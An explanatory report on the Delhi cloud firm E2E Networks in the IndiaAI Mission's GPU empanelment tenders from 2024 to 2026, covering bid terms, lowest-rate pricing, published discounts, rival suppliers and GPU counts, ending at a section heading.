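# E2E Networks in the IndiaAI Mission's GPU tenders

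## How the 2024 tender and its subsidy worked

E2E Networks is a cloud company in Delhi that rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. It also sells storage, managed databases and general computing capacity, which it says are aimed at Indian start-ups and smaller businesses. In 2024 it was small compared with some of the companies it would bid against, such as Jio Platforms and Tata Communications. Its turnover over the preceding three years probably averaged between ₹50 crore and ₹100 crore a year (a crore is 10 million), judging by a remark its chief executive, Tarun Dua, made about the tender's entry terms. In January 2025 E2E became one of ten companies that qualified to supply computing power to the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme.

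The Union Cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore. The money covers seven areas, including computing, datasets, training, start-up finance and AI safety. Organiser's *Government accelerates IndiaAI GPU access portal as DeepSeek challenges AI compute norms* (2025) put the allocation for computing at ₹4,563.36 crore, or 44% of the budget, with a target of at least 10,000 GPUs. IndiaAI, a division set up under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), runs the programme.

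### Why the state rented

S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, said in 2024 that the government preferred using private suppliers to buying 10,000 GPUs for a public data centre, mainly because it would be faster. According to ELE Times' *Centre willing to fund 50% cost of creating 10,000 GPU capacity*, Krishnan told a business summit that private institutions would create the capacity and the state would cover up to half the cost. The state might do this through viability gap funding, a grant that makes an otherwise unprofitable project worth building, or through vouchers for users. The scheme that followed resembles the voucher option, but with a lower subsidy percentage.

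Later figures support the argument that renting was faster. MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a parliamentary answer from February, reported that the National Supercomputing Mission, a public programme dating from 2015, had 1,132 GPUs "under various stages of commissioning". The IndiaAI bidders had offered 18,693, of which 14,461 were already installed. But much of that stock probably belonged to the data-centre firm Yotta, whose chief executive, Sunil Gupta, claimed more than 10,000 GPUs of ready capacity in CIO Insider's *IT Ministry Issues Letters of Intent to Bidders for the Common Compute* (2025). Without Yotta's earlier purchases, renting would have looked much slower.

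Price was the other difficulty. When the tender opened, the Press Trust of India, in Business Standard's *Govt invites bids to empanel AI infra providers under Rs 10,372cr mission* (2024), cited an estimate that renting a GPU cost twice as much in India as in countries with large installed stocks. The tender addressed that gap by having suppliers compete on hourly rates. Renting also moves the risk of idle machines to the supplier, since IndiaAI pays only for compute that someone uses. BasisPoint Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* warned that publicly owned compute could become expensive and underused if demand did not last.

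### Who could bid

IndiaAI published its Request for Empanelment (RFE) on 16 August 2024. Empanelment is admission to a list of approved suppliers at fixed rates. It makes a firm eligible for orders but does not guarantee any, and the RFE expressly stated that it was not an offer to enter into a procurement agreement.

A company could bid alone or lead a consortium. It had to make 1,000 "AI compute units" (GPUs or comparable AI chips) available through its cloud platform within six months of signing an agreement. The RFE also set minimums for turnover, chip speed and memory, and bidders had to show a confirmed purchase order for the 1,000 units.

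Telecomlive's *To accommodate start-ups, MeitY relaxes AI compute procurement norms* reported that smaller companies complained these terms would exclude them and favour large ones. More than 50 providers had attended the pre-bid meeting on 29 August, and the ministry relaxed several of the terms. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* and SME Connect's *Small Companies can now chase India's giant AI dreams* (2024), the latter a repost of an Economic Times report, described the corrected terms of 27 September. Speeds in the table are in TFLOPS, trillions of calculations per second, at half precision (16-bit numbers).

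| Term | August 2024 | From 27 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual turnover over three years, lead bidder | ₹100 crore | ₹50 crore |
| Turnover, other consortium members | ₹50 crore | ₹25 crore |
| Minimum speed of a compute unit | 300 TFLOPS | 150 TFLOPS |
| Minimum memory of a compute unit | 40 GB | 24 GB |
| Minimum number of compute units | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proof of supply | Purchase order with the bid | Bank guarantee first, purchase order within three months of winning a place |

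The turnover requirement mattered most for E2E. Dua told the Economic Times that the relaxation had "allowed us to qualify directly". If so, E2E's three-year average turnover was above ₹50 crore and below ₹100 crore, and the correction allowed it to bid alone. Under the August terms, a firm of its size could still have taken part by joining a consortium behind a larger lead bidder, and small companies had spent early September looking for such partners. But a junior partner would have had far less control over the price, and E2E later stood out on price.

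Telecomlive's *AI mission* reported that the lower chip specifications also opened the tender to low-cost GPUs. Under the old 40 GB memory minimum, bidders could not have counted Nvidia's L4, which has 24 GB, toward the 1,000 units. The old minimum would also have excluded Amazon's Inferentia2 and Trainium chips, which appear in the bids with 32 GB. E2E later made the lowest bid for a single L4.

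Sumant Parimal, founding partner of the advisory firm Innogress Ventures, thought the concessions did not go far enough, citing the new bank guarantee, which the ministry set at ₹1 crore for every ten GPUs. A bidder with no purchase order would forfeit the money if it failed to submit one in time, and Nvidia controlled most of the GPU supply. He thought that only companies with turnovers of ₹200–500 crore could take such a risk and that the tender suited "large corporations and Big Tech".

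The figures support Parimal's argument, since a guarantee for the full 1,000 units comes to ₹100 crore, twice the annual turnover of a firm that just cleared the new threshold. A small company that already owned or had ordered GPUs was in a much better position than one that planned to buy them after winning. The evidence for Parimal's point about Big Tech is weaker. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sent people to the pre-bid meeting, but IndiaAI's *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services* lists none of them among the 19 bidders. The relaxation therefore helped at least one established small cloud company, but there is little sign that it helped start-ups with no hardware.

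The September correction also added new conditions, including a maximum power usage effectiveness of 1.35 for each data centre. This meant that the whole site could use at most 1.35 units of electricity for every unit its computing equipment used. One cloud executive, speaking anonymously, thought this limit alone might eliminate several bidders.

Bidders also had to follow the government's Make in India purchasing rules. According to Drishti IAS, a publisher for civil-service candidates, the rules admitted only Class I suppliers, with at least 50% local content, and Class II suppliers, with 20% to 50%. Every accelerator in the first round came from Nvidia, AMD, Intel or Amazon, so in practice the rules did not require Indian chips.

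### From technical marks to a place in the queue

After four corrections and several extensions, bidding closed on 28 November 2024. Each bidder submitted separate technical and financial proposals, as set out in IndiaAI's *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024). Officials opened the technical proposals on 2 December and left the financial ones sealed.

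In the technical score, a bidder earned one mark for every 20 compute units it already had above 50, up to 15 marks. It earned five bonus marks if at least half its installed capacity could handle double-precision (64-bit) calculations, which matter more in scientific work than in most AI. Gupta welcomed this as a reward for companies that had invested early. The cap limited that reward, since a bidder with 350 units earned as many marks for the size of its capacity as one with 10,000.

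The evaluation determined which bidders qualified to have their prices opened, and those bidders were then ranked by price. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) reports that 13 of the 19 bidders passed the initial check and gave presentations, and ten qualified for the price opening on 22 January 2025.

Bidders competed separately in 30 categories of hardware, so the tender had no single winning price. One Nvidia H100 (written 1x) was in a different category from a server holding eight of them (8x), and different versions of the same chip also had their own categories. In each category, a bidder quoted an hourly rate for on-demand use, without commitment, and lower or equal rates for reservations of one, six and twelve months. The lowest rate, and the firm that bid it, are called L1. The L1 firm sometimes varied with the length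 of the booking. For a single AMD MI300X, Jio Platforms was lowest up to six months and CtrlS, a data-centre operator, was lowest for twelve.

The L1 bidder joined the panel first. Every other bidder in the category, however high its bid, could then join by agreeing to match the L1 rate. The ministry sent letters of intent on 7 February 2025 and gave companies until 12 February to decide.

Grover (2025), in *Locuz, Jio to get headstart in supplying GPUs*, reported that suppliers other than the lowest (L1) bidders would get a chance only once the L1 bidders had exhausted their capacity or could not provide it. Accounts differ on what happens next. According to Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress* (2025), requests then go to the remaining suppliers in turn, while Convergence Now described the terms as sending an unmet order to the next-lowest bidder. A second-ranked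 supplier would get a share of the overflow under the first account, but all of it under the second until its own GPUs ran out.

Gupta expected the second. He told CIO Insider that Yotta would offer the next 8,192 GPUs "as soon as E2E exhausts their 700 committed H100 GPUs". Under price matching, a bidder with 700 GPUs could set the price for a rival with more than ten times as many, sell out first, and leave the rival to supply most of the volume at that price. Even an L1 bidder could receive work only after it had obtained its GPUs and connected them to the IndiaAI Compute Portal, the government's booking site.

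A place on the panel lasts 36 months and can be extended by 12. IndiaAI invites fresh proposals every quarter, and the revised rates may be "same or lower than the existing L1 rates", according to the RFE clause reproduced in Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads*. The ministry also opened the process to new companies with a further RFE on 21 February 2025. MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) gave the purpose as keeping pace with changes in technology and market prices.

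The quarterly round can lower the government's rate for an H100 if the market rate falls, but a supplier cannot use it to ask for more if the market rate rises. The supplier can instead decline to offer additional GPUs, or invest in newer models, which have no L1 rate to undercut yet. The clause's effect on later bidding was more complicated than the simple buyer protection it probably seemed to offer in early 2025, when rental prices were expected to fall.

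### Who pays for a GPU-hour

The L1 rate is the full price the supplier receives per GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour), before any subsidy. The supplier earns nothing for hours that nobody books. IndiaAI approves the user and the project, then pays up to 40% of the cost of the compute the project uses. The user pays the supplier the rest. At a rate of ₹100 per GPU-hour with the full subsidy, IndiaAI pays ₹40 and the user pays ₹60.

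Researchers, students, start-ups, smaller businesses and government bodies can apply through the portal, where IndiaAI lists the eligibility criteria for each group. For example, an academic can qualify with an h-index of 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), and a start-up needs recognition from the government's industry department. Applicants submit a technical proposal and a draft bill. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours (about 26 days on an eight-GPU server) and sends larger ones to a committee. An approval lapses if the user doesn't begin within 30 days.

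Companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, come under a separate call for proposals. MeitY offered them equity investment, as well as grants and compute credits released as they reach agreed milestones. It is unclear how much of their computing bill the government covers. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* reported that they receive a full subsidy and that the 40% limit applies to other work. But the same article said that Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up with the largest allocation, received a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a project costing ₹246.71 crore, or 40%.

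The subsidy did involve equity, at least in Sarvam's case. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported in June 2026 that the company had issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, debt that must convert into shares, in return for subsidised computing. The government expected to own 1–2% of the company, worth $15–30 million at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. This may also explain the conflicting percentages. The ordinary subsidy could be 40%, with the state covering the rest in exchange for the debentures, but this is a guess because neither outlet reported that split.

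## The first round: E2E's bids and its rivals', December 2024 to April 2025

Ten of the 19 bidders reached the price opening. MeitY named them on 30 January 2025, when it published the lowest prices. They were CMS Computers, CtrlS Datacenters, E2E Networks, Jio Platforms, Locuz Enterprise Solutions, NxtGen Datacenter and Cloud Technologies, Orient Technologies, Tata Communications, Vensysco Technologies and Yotta Data Services.

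Nine of the bidders on IndiaAI's December list dropped out: CloudThat, Cyfuture, Hostin, I2k2, Ishan Infotech, Path Infotech, Shezar, Sify Digital and Unicloud Labs. Cyfuture, Ishan and Sify joined the panel later.

E2E held its quarterly investor call on 22 January, the day of the price opening. In E2E Networks' *Q3 FY25 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Tarun Dua said the company had nearly 700 H100s, 256 H200s (a newer version of the H100 with more memory) and around 700 other GPUs. The H100s and H200s were underused. Quarterly revenue had fallen 12.6% to ₹41.6 crore, mainly because large customers had stopped or scaled down their training runs. Bidding had closed midway through that quarter, so E2E probably set its prices knowing it had idle machines to fill.

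### E2E's six winning prices

E2E was the L1 bidder in six of the 30 categories, at all four booking lengths. The government's Press Information Bureau published the rates below. They are in rupees per hour for the whole unit, so the 8x row gives the price of eight GPUs. SXM is the version of the H100 that mounts directly on a server board, with fast links to the other GPUs.

| Category | On demand | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
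|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB (1x) | 136 | 89 | 85 | 81 |
| A100 80 GB (1x) | 151 | 99 | 95 | 90 |
| H100 SXM (1x) | 170 | 149 | 139 | 130 |
| H100 SXM (8x) | 1,360 | 1,192 | 1,112 | 1,040 |
| L4 (1x) | 50 | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| L40S (4x) | 340 | 220 | 220 | 200 |

E2E priced its eight-GPU H100 server at exactly eight times the price of a single H100, but it discounted long bookings. A twelve-month booking cut the hourly price of an H100 by 24% and that of an L4 by half.

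For example, E2E charges ₹1,112 an hour, or ₹139 per GPU, before subsidy when a start-up reserves an H100 server for six months. With the full 40% subsidy, IndiaAI pays ₹55.60 per GPU-hour and the start-up pays ₹83.40. At the exchange rate of the time, about ₹86.5 to the dollar, E2E receives $1.61 per GPU-hour, of which the start-up pays 96 cents. The whole server costs about ₹8 lakh (₹800,000) for a 30-day month, of which the start-up pays ₹4.8 lakh.

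E2E also bid zero for network traffic. A separate Press Information Bureau table shows that six companies offered free transfers into their clouds, but only E2E offered free transfers out. The listed market price for outgoing data was ₹14.82 per gigabyte, so free outgoing transfers could matter to a user moving a large dataset or model.

### What the other bidders won

Four other companies won the remaining 24 categories on on-demand price.

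| Lowest bidder | Categories won | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Locuz | 10 | Seven configurations of Amazon's Inferentia2 and Trainium chips; eight-GPU servers of the A100 40 GB, A100 80 GB and H100 PCIe |
| NxtGen | 7 | AMD MI325X (1x and 8x), Intel Gaudi 2 (1x), H100 NVL (1x), H200 SXM (1x and 8x), L40S (1x) |
| E2E | 6 | The six listed above |
| Jio | 6 | AMD MI300X (1x and 8x), H100 NVL (4x), H200 NVL (1x and 8x), L4 (8x) |
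| CtrlS | 1 | H100 PCIe (1x) |

Yotta, Tata Communications, CMS, Orient and Vensysco did not bid the lowest price in any GPU category, so they could supply GPUs only by matching another bidder's rate. Yotta's only lowest (L1) bid was for object storage, at ₹0.84 per gigabyte a month.

A bidder could win many categories without being cheap. Locuz, a partner of Amazon Web Services (AWS), won the most, but its eight-GPU A100 40 GB server cost ₹415 per GPU-hour on demand, three times E2E's rate for a single A100 40 GB. Its H100 PCIe server cost ₹1,246 per GPU-hour, while CtrlS offered a single H100 PCIe (the plug-in card version) for ₹252. Locuz probably faced little or no competition in those server categories. Users who did not need eight GPUs in one machine would have had no reason to pay its price.

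NxtGen's bid for the H200 mattered more to E2E. NxtGen asked ₹140 on demand for a single H200 SXM, ₹30 less than E2E's bid for the older H100. For a twelve-month booking of a full server, NxtGen bid ₹98 per GPU and E2E bid ₹130. E2E had the lowest price for an H100 SXM, but a customer choosing between the two chips would have preferred NxtGen's H200 while NxtGen had any available.

E2E also had H200s but could offer them only at NxtGen's price. In *Intimation under Regulation 30* (2025), a stock exchange filing of 7 February, E2E Networks told investors that it could match the L1 rates in categories where it was not the lowest bidder. It evidently did so for the H200, because it later counted 256 of them among the GPUs it had committed.

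### How large the discounts were

The government published each L1 bid beside a "market price" and a percentage discount. E2E's H100 server had the largest discounts of any GPU category, at 87.87% on demand and 89.87% for a year, but these figures are misleading.

The table gives the on-demand market price of the eight-GPU server as ₹11,208.48 an hour, or ₹1,401 per GPU. But it gives the market price of a single H100 SXM as ₹480. Eight of those would cost ₹3,840, and E2E's bid of ₹1,360 is about 65% below that. This is a calculation from the official table, and the other booking lengths give much the same answer:

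| H100 SXM (8x) | Published discount | Discount from eight times the single-GPU market price |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | 87.87% | 64.6% |
| 1 month | 88.39% | 66.9% |
| 6 months | 89.17% | 65.3% |
| 12 months | 89.87% | 63.1% |

₹11,208.48 is also listed as the market price of Locuz's H100 PCIe server. Since Locuz sells AWS services, the ministry may have taken an AWS list price and applied it to both kinds of server. The single-GPU price must have come from somewhere else. Other inconsistencies run in the opposite direction. For example, the listed market price of an eight-GPU H200 NVL server is about a third lower than eight times the single-GPU price, which makes Jio's discount look smaller than it would if calculated from the single-GPU price.

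The ministry's overall figure is more reliable. MeitY told parliament on 7 February that the average discount from market prices was 42%, or 47% for higher-precision GPUs. A simple average of all 120 discounts in the table also comes to 42%, so the ministry probably gave every category and booking length equal weight. Correcting E2E's server discount would lower the average by less than one percentage point. But the average does not measure how much a typical user saved, because it gives an obscure Trainium configuration as much weight as the H100.

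Even the 65% figure may overstate what E2E gave up, because it is a discount from a list price that large customers may never have paid. In E2E Networks' *Q4 FY '25 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), held on 17 April, an investor asked Dua about a discount of about 80%. Dua said that was "not true" and put the gap between E2E's bids and the street price at 20–25%. If that applied to the on-demand H100, the street price was roughly ₹213–227, or about $2.50–2.60.

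Yotta's response supports Dua. *Yotta to offer 15% discount on GPUs to match L1 offer* (Grover, 2025) reported that Yotta would cut its quoted H100 price by about 15% to match the lowest bid. If the cut applied to the on-demand rate, Yotta's original bid was around ₹200. Yotta, the largest supplier in the tender, had therefore also bid far below the listed ₹480, and E2E had beaten it by a fairly ordinary margin.

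### The dispute over low prices

Some bidders disliked the result. Bizz Buzz's *India AI mission GPU hourly pricing aggressively low* (2025), citing an Economic Times report, quoted an unnamed bidder who feared that customers elsewhere would demand the same rates. If Yotta lowered its prices for the Mission, for example, its international customers would ask why they were paying more for similar GPUs. A supplier might then lose more on its existing contracts than it gained from the government's users.

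A. S. Rajgopal, NxtGen's chief executive, denied that his company's prices were predatory. He argued that a service business earns its revenue continuously, so a loss-making price would add up to a large loss over time. He said NxtGen wanted a "fair margin" and did not set a market price at four times what it would accept. In the official table, though, the market price of the H200 SXM is 4.6 times NxtGen's bid. It is unclear whose list price that was.

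Dua gave a more detailed defence in April, saying the Mission would bring E2E large, long-running jobs without the usual spending on sales, marketing and free trials. E2E had passed on those savings, along with "maybe some bit more discount with a view to win the bid". This also partly answers the unnamed bidder, because a supplier can tell other customers that the government's users cost less to serve. That explanation would be less convincing to a large customer that also books GPUs for a year at a time.

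Dua called the pricing "commercially viable" and expected Mission work to earn close to E2E's usual EBITDA margin of 60%. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and depreciation, so it leaves out the cost of buying the GPUs, the main consideration here. The call gives enough figures for a rough check. E2E had ₹626 crore of equipment awaiting use, mostly 2,048 new H200s, which puts each GPU at about ₹30 lakh. Renting out an H200 for every hour of the year at the six-month L1 rate of ₹118 an hour would bring in about ₹10.3 lakh. At a 60% margin, E2E would keep ₹6.2 lakh of that and take nearly five years to recover the GPU's price.

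Dua expected "five good years" from a GPU. At NxtGen's price for the H200, E2E could recover the cost of the machines in that time only if they were almost never idle, and that excludes interest. With 85% use and the same margin, it would take almost six years. The H100 at ₹139 looks safer, assuming it cost no more to buy than the H200. I would not call either price predatory, but both left little room for another quarter like the one E2E had just had, when its EBITDA margin fell to 40% while GPUs were idle or on unpaid trials.

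Rajgopal also objected to the government paying high prices for slow GPUs, according to CIO Insider, and said there would be "no takers" for the A100 and L4. He had an interest in saying so, because NxtGen was selling the H200 and E2E was the lowest bidder for the single A100 and single L4. He was still right about the A100. E2E's A100 80 GB cost ₹151 on demand, more than NxtGen's far faster H200 at ₹140. Even on a twelve-month booking, it was only 10% cheaper. His argument is weaker for the L4, which at ₹25–50 an hour could suit students and small applications that don't need an H200.

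Government officials presented the low rates as a success. In its answer to parliament, MeitY called them "highly competitive" but did not discuss the effect on suppliers' other customers. According to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw compared the average Indian rate of ₹115.85 per GPU-hour with a global rate of $2.50–3.00. At ₹86.5 to the dollar, ₹115.85 is $1.34, which is less than half of $3.00 but slightly more than half of $2.50.

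The Indian average also includes cheap chips such as the L4, so MeitY's average for higher-precision GPUs, ₹150 or $1.73, is probably fairer to compare with the global range. That comparison gives a saving of about 31–42% before the subsidy. The price is still good, given how expensive GPU rental in India had reportedly been.

### From 18,693 GPUs offered to 14,517 matched

The bidders matched the L1 rates for only some of the 18,693 GPUs they had offered. Agrawal (2025), in *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs*, reported that the companies had until 14 February, two days after the date first reported, and matched the rates for about 14,000 GPUs. MeitY gave the exact figure of 14,517 in March. The other 4,176 GPUs, 22% of the original offer, were not added to the panel at that stage.

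The counts of matched GPUs (14,517) and of offered GPUs that were already installed (14,461) are close only by coincidence. The installed count dates from before the matching deadline, so it may include machines whose owners later refused the L1 rate. An official told Agrawal that suppliers including Jio and CtrlS still had to buy about 4,000 of the matched GPUs.

Yotta seems to have maintained its full offer. Three days after the deadline, Yotta (2025) committed 9,216 GPUs to the Mission in phases: 8,192 H100s and 1,024 L40S chips. If Yotta matched the L1 rates for all of them, the other nine bidders matched only 5,301 of the 9,477 they had offered. Yotta would then have supplied 63% of the matched GPUs, though it had won none of the GPU categories.

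One possible reason is that Yotta had already paid for much of its hardware. Gupta told Grover that 6,000 of its proposed GPUs were available. A company that has already paid for its GPUs has to compare the L1 rate with leaving them idle, while a company that has yet to buy them has to recover the full purchase price. E2E was in the same position as Yotta, with fewer GPUs.

Press reports in April credited E2E with 1,353 GPUs, but the company later put the number at about 1,256 in Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*: 700 H100s, 256 H200s and about 100 each of the A100, L40S and L4. The higher figure is probably what E2E originally offered and the lower one what it finally committed. The April reports also gave 9,216 for Yotta and 1,088 for NxtGen. Subtracting the three companies' April figures from the 18,693 GPUs offered leaves 7,036 for the other seven bidders, almost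 exactly the tender's minimum of 1,000 each. The April figures therefore appear to be offers, not shares of the 14,517.

### The first work

IndiaAI's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, had expected L1 bidders such as Jio and CtrlS to receive work by the second week of April, according to Inc42. By late April only Yotta, E2E and NxtGen had obtained their GPUs and connected them to the compute portal, so the ministry assigned the first workloads to these three. The other suppliers had until August, six months from their letters of intent, to make their GPUs available.

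Some reports made this step sound like a new contract award. *India's AI Ambitions Gain Traction as MeitY Awards Tender* (Kumar, 2025) described the three companies as the final list in a tender worth around ₹10,000 crore. But that sum is roughly the budget of the entire Mission, and the other seven companies remained on the panel. Communications Today listed Yotta as an L1 bidder "in several categories", which the official table contradicts. The reported counts of 9,216, 1,353 and 1,088 were the most each company had offered to supply, not orders.

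Yotta might not have had to wait long behind E2E for work. Dua told investors on 17 April that applicants building Indian language models typically needed "hundreds to thousands of GPUs". One such project could use all 700 of E2E's H100s, and the rest of its work could go to Yotta.

At the time of that call, E2E was still waiting for its Mission workloads, which Dua hoped would arrive within a couple of weeks. He estimated that the programme would generate about ₹3,500 crore a year in spending, including the users' share, and wanted E2E to get at least 10% of it, rising to perhaps 20–25%. Ten percent would be ₹350 crore a year, more than twice E2E's total revenue of ₹164 crore in the year to March 2025.

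The 1,353 GPUs in E2E's bid could not have earned that much. Renting them all out at the on-demand H100 rate for every hour of the year would have brought in about ₹200 crore. The 2,048 H200s E2E bought around the end of March made the target more plausible, and Dua said expected demand from the Mission was "a big part" of the decision to expand so quickly.

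## Later rounds and E2E's orders, May 2025 to January 2026

Officials opened the price bids for IndiaAI's second round on 22 May 2025. E2E was not among the seven companies in the round. Locuz, Vensysco and Yotta returned from the first round, while Cyfuture, Ishan Infotech, Sify and Netmagic were new to the panel. Netmagic bid with an NTT data-centre company and the start-up Neysa.

The government announced in *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (Press Information Bureau, 2025) that the round had added 15,916 GPUs to the 18,417 already on the panel, for a total of 34,333. Yotta's 8,192 B200s, from the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200, made up just over half of the addition. The earlier figure of 18,417 is 3,900 higher than the number of GPUs for which first-round bidders had matched the L1 rates by March, which was 14,517. Either they matched the rates for the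 remainder that spring, or the ministry had gone back to counting something closer to offers.

### Who cut E2E's prices by 10%

Second-round rates were lower in five of the six categories E2E had won. The sixth, the single A100 40 GB, did not appear in the new price table, so nobody won it. The rates below are on-demand prices in rupees per hour for the whole unit.

| Category | E2E's first-round bid | Second-round L1 rate | New L1 bidder | Change |
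|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80 GB (1x) | 151 | 135.90 | Cyfuture | −10.0% |
| H100 SXM (1x) | 170 | 153 | Cyfuture | −10.0% |
| H100 SXM (8x) | 1,360 | 1,224 | Cyfuture | −10.0% |
| L4 (1x) | 50 | 45.07 | Sify | −9.9% |
| L40S (4x) | 340 | 306 | Cyfuture | −10.0% |

Cyfuture's one-month rates in its four categories were also exactly 10% below E2E's. On 13 March 2026, IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026), a guide that matches common AI tasks to hardware, still listed the same prices of ₹1,224 for the H100 server, ₹135.90 for the A100 80 GB and ₹306 for the four L40S chips. Only the L4's price had changed, to ₹44.86.

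Cyfuture almost certainly based its prices on the first-round rates, which the government had published in January. It also bid exactly 10% below NxtGen for the AMD MI325X and the single L40S. For a single AMD MI300X it bid ₹168.224, which is exactly 20% below Jio's ₹210.28 and hard to explain otherwise, because it includes a fraction of a paisa.

A tender rule does not explain the round figure. Netmagic became the L1 bidder for the H200 SXM by repeating NxtGen's old rates of ₹140 for one GPU and ₹1,125 for eight. For a single H100 NVL, Netmagic's winning on-demand bid of ₹168.74 was higher than NxtGen's ₹140 in the first round. Vensysco seems to have used the published rates differently. It priced its H100 PCIe server at ₹251 per GPU, one rupee less than CtrlS had asked for a single card and 80% less than Locuz's old server price.

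Cyfuture therefore seems to have chosen the 10% itself, though its reasons are unclear. The B200 rate also fell by a uniform 10% in April 2026, according to telecomlive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026).

Cyfuture had few GPUs to offer at its new prices. IndiaAI's later list of the panel shows it with 168 H100s, 1% of the panel's total. E2E still had to follow its smaller rival's prices or risk losing bookings, the same position E2E had put Yotta in during the first round.

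### The third round and continuous entry

On 31 May 2025, *India Likely to Possess 46K GPUs in a Fortnight* (Aryan, 2025) reported that officials expected the third round to bring the total to around 46,000 GPUs by 10 June. But the round added only about 3,850, for a total of roughly 38,180.

No new companies joined. According to telecomlive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster*, IndiaAI's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, said Locuz had added 1,300 H100s and Sify had added 2,500 chips of three kinds. Ishan added 50 Trillium TPUs, which Google designed for AI work. Vensysco lowered its prices without adding hardware.

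Price changes were small, and StartupTalky's *IndiaAI to Procure 3,800+ GPUs in Third Tender to Boost AI Infrastructure* reported that IndiaAI expected companies from the first two rounds to match the revised rates. The March 2026 price guide suggests that, apart from the L4, the clearest change was in the H200. The price of a two-GPU unit fell from ₹679.74 to ₹510, and that of a four-GPU unit from ₹1,360.18 to ₹1,020. Sify may have made these cuts, since it was adding H200s and L4s. Even after the cuts, four H200s cost nearly as much as a server of eight, which was priced at ₹1,125.

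Aryan also reported that after the third round the ministry would move to continuous empanelment, which would let any company willing to match the lowest rate offer GPUs without waiting for another round. E2E probably got more of its machines onto the panel this way, since it took no part in the second round and added nothing in the third.

### How E2E reached 3,401 GPUs

IndiaAI's panel list shows 14 providers and 45,081 chips.

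| Provider | Chips listed | Largest holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta | 17,408 | 8,192 H100; 8,192 B200 |
| Ishan Infotech | 5,552 | 4,548 Google Trillium |
| Locuz | 4,400 | 2,100 H200; 2,000 H100 |
| Sify | 3,504 | 1,200 H200; 1,000 L4; 1,000 Google Trillium |
| E2E | 3,401 | 2,304 H200; 716 H100 |
| Vensysco | 2,400 | 2,000 H100 |
| Cyfuture | 1,232 | 400 A100 |
| NxtGen | 1,080 | 512 H200; 512 AMD MI325X |
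| Tata Communications | 1,060 | 448 H200 |
| Netmagic | 1,040 | 496 H100 |
| CtrlS | 1,004 | 620 H100 |
| CMS, Jio and Orient | 1,000 each | 752 H200 (Jio); 700 H100 (CMS and Orient) |

The list is undated, but IndiaAI must have compiled it after the third round, because its total is well above 38,180. It probably predates the fourth round's letters of intent, issued in April 2026, since it includes none of the companies that joined then.

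E2E's other GPUs were 176 A100s, 104 L4s and 101 L40S chips. Its total rose by 2,048, from 1,353 in the first round to 3,401. The 2,048 H200s it bought around the end of March 2025 account for the whole increase and, with the 256 it already had, make up the 2,304 H200s on the list.

E2E described 1,256 GPUs to Inc42 in mid-2025, fewer than the 1,353 in its bid. The lower figure was probably an approximate count that left out 76 A100s rather than a smaller commitment, since E2E gave round numbers for most models and the breakdown includes all 1,353.

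E2E ranked fifth, with 7.5% of the panel's GPUs against Yotta's 39%. It had the most H200s, though, with 29% of the total, and both of its large Mission orders would be for that chip. The 3,401 GPUs also made up most of E2E's capacity, which Tarun Dua put at just over 3,900 GPUs in E2E Networks' *Q2 & H1 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), held that November.

As noted earlier, American cloud companies did not bid under their own names, but they could still sell to the Mission through Indian partners. The list names Google Cloud as the provider behind both Ishan's and Sify's bids, and Inc42 described Locuz and Vensysco as partners of Amazon Web Services. These four Indian companies together account for 35% of the listed chips.

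### Jio, CtrlS and the installation deadline

By June 2025 the panel had installed just over 17,300 GPUs, about half of the 34,333 announced the month before. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reported that Jio and CtrlS had yet to install any of theirs. CtrlS had shown its purchase orders, while Jio was still buying 752 H200s and 268 MI300Xs and expected to connect its systems to the compute portal by the third quarter of the year.

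IndiaAI raised the matter at a review meeting. According to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*, the two companies replied that they had until 7 August. They were right, so in June they were slow but not yet in breach. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. Both remain on the panel list, but its figures are for accepted GPUs, not installed ones.

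Other suppliers were also waiting for hardware. Yotta had installed nearly half of its allocation. It had received 4,096 H100s for Sarvam's large language model in early May, and another 2,592 were due by 10 July. Engineers from Yotta and Nvidia were still commissioning and testing GPUs at Yotta's Navi Mumbai data centre. NxtGen had installed 51% of its GPUs. Cyfuture had just undercut E2E's H100 price by 10%, but it had installed only 4% of its GPUs and could serve very few users at the lower price.

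E2E told Inc42 that it was the only provider to make all its GPUs available "on day one", while others had relied on purchase orders. The figures for Yotta and NxtGen are consistent with this claim. But E2E had promised far fewer GPUs than Yotta, whose half-finished installation was already more than three times the size of E2E's.

The reported total of 17,300 may also be too high. If Yotta's percentage refers to its first-round commitment, then Yotta, E2E, NxtGen and Cyfuture account for only about 6,500 installed GPUs. The remaining companies, excluding Jio and CtrlS, would have to account for nearly 11,000. This is plausible only if the count includes a lot of existing Amazon and Google capacity that their Indian partners could resell.

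### The Gan AI order

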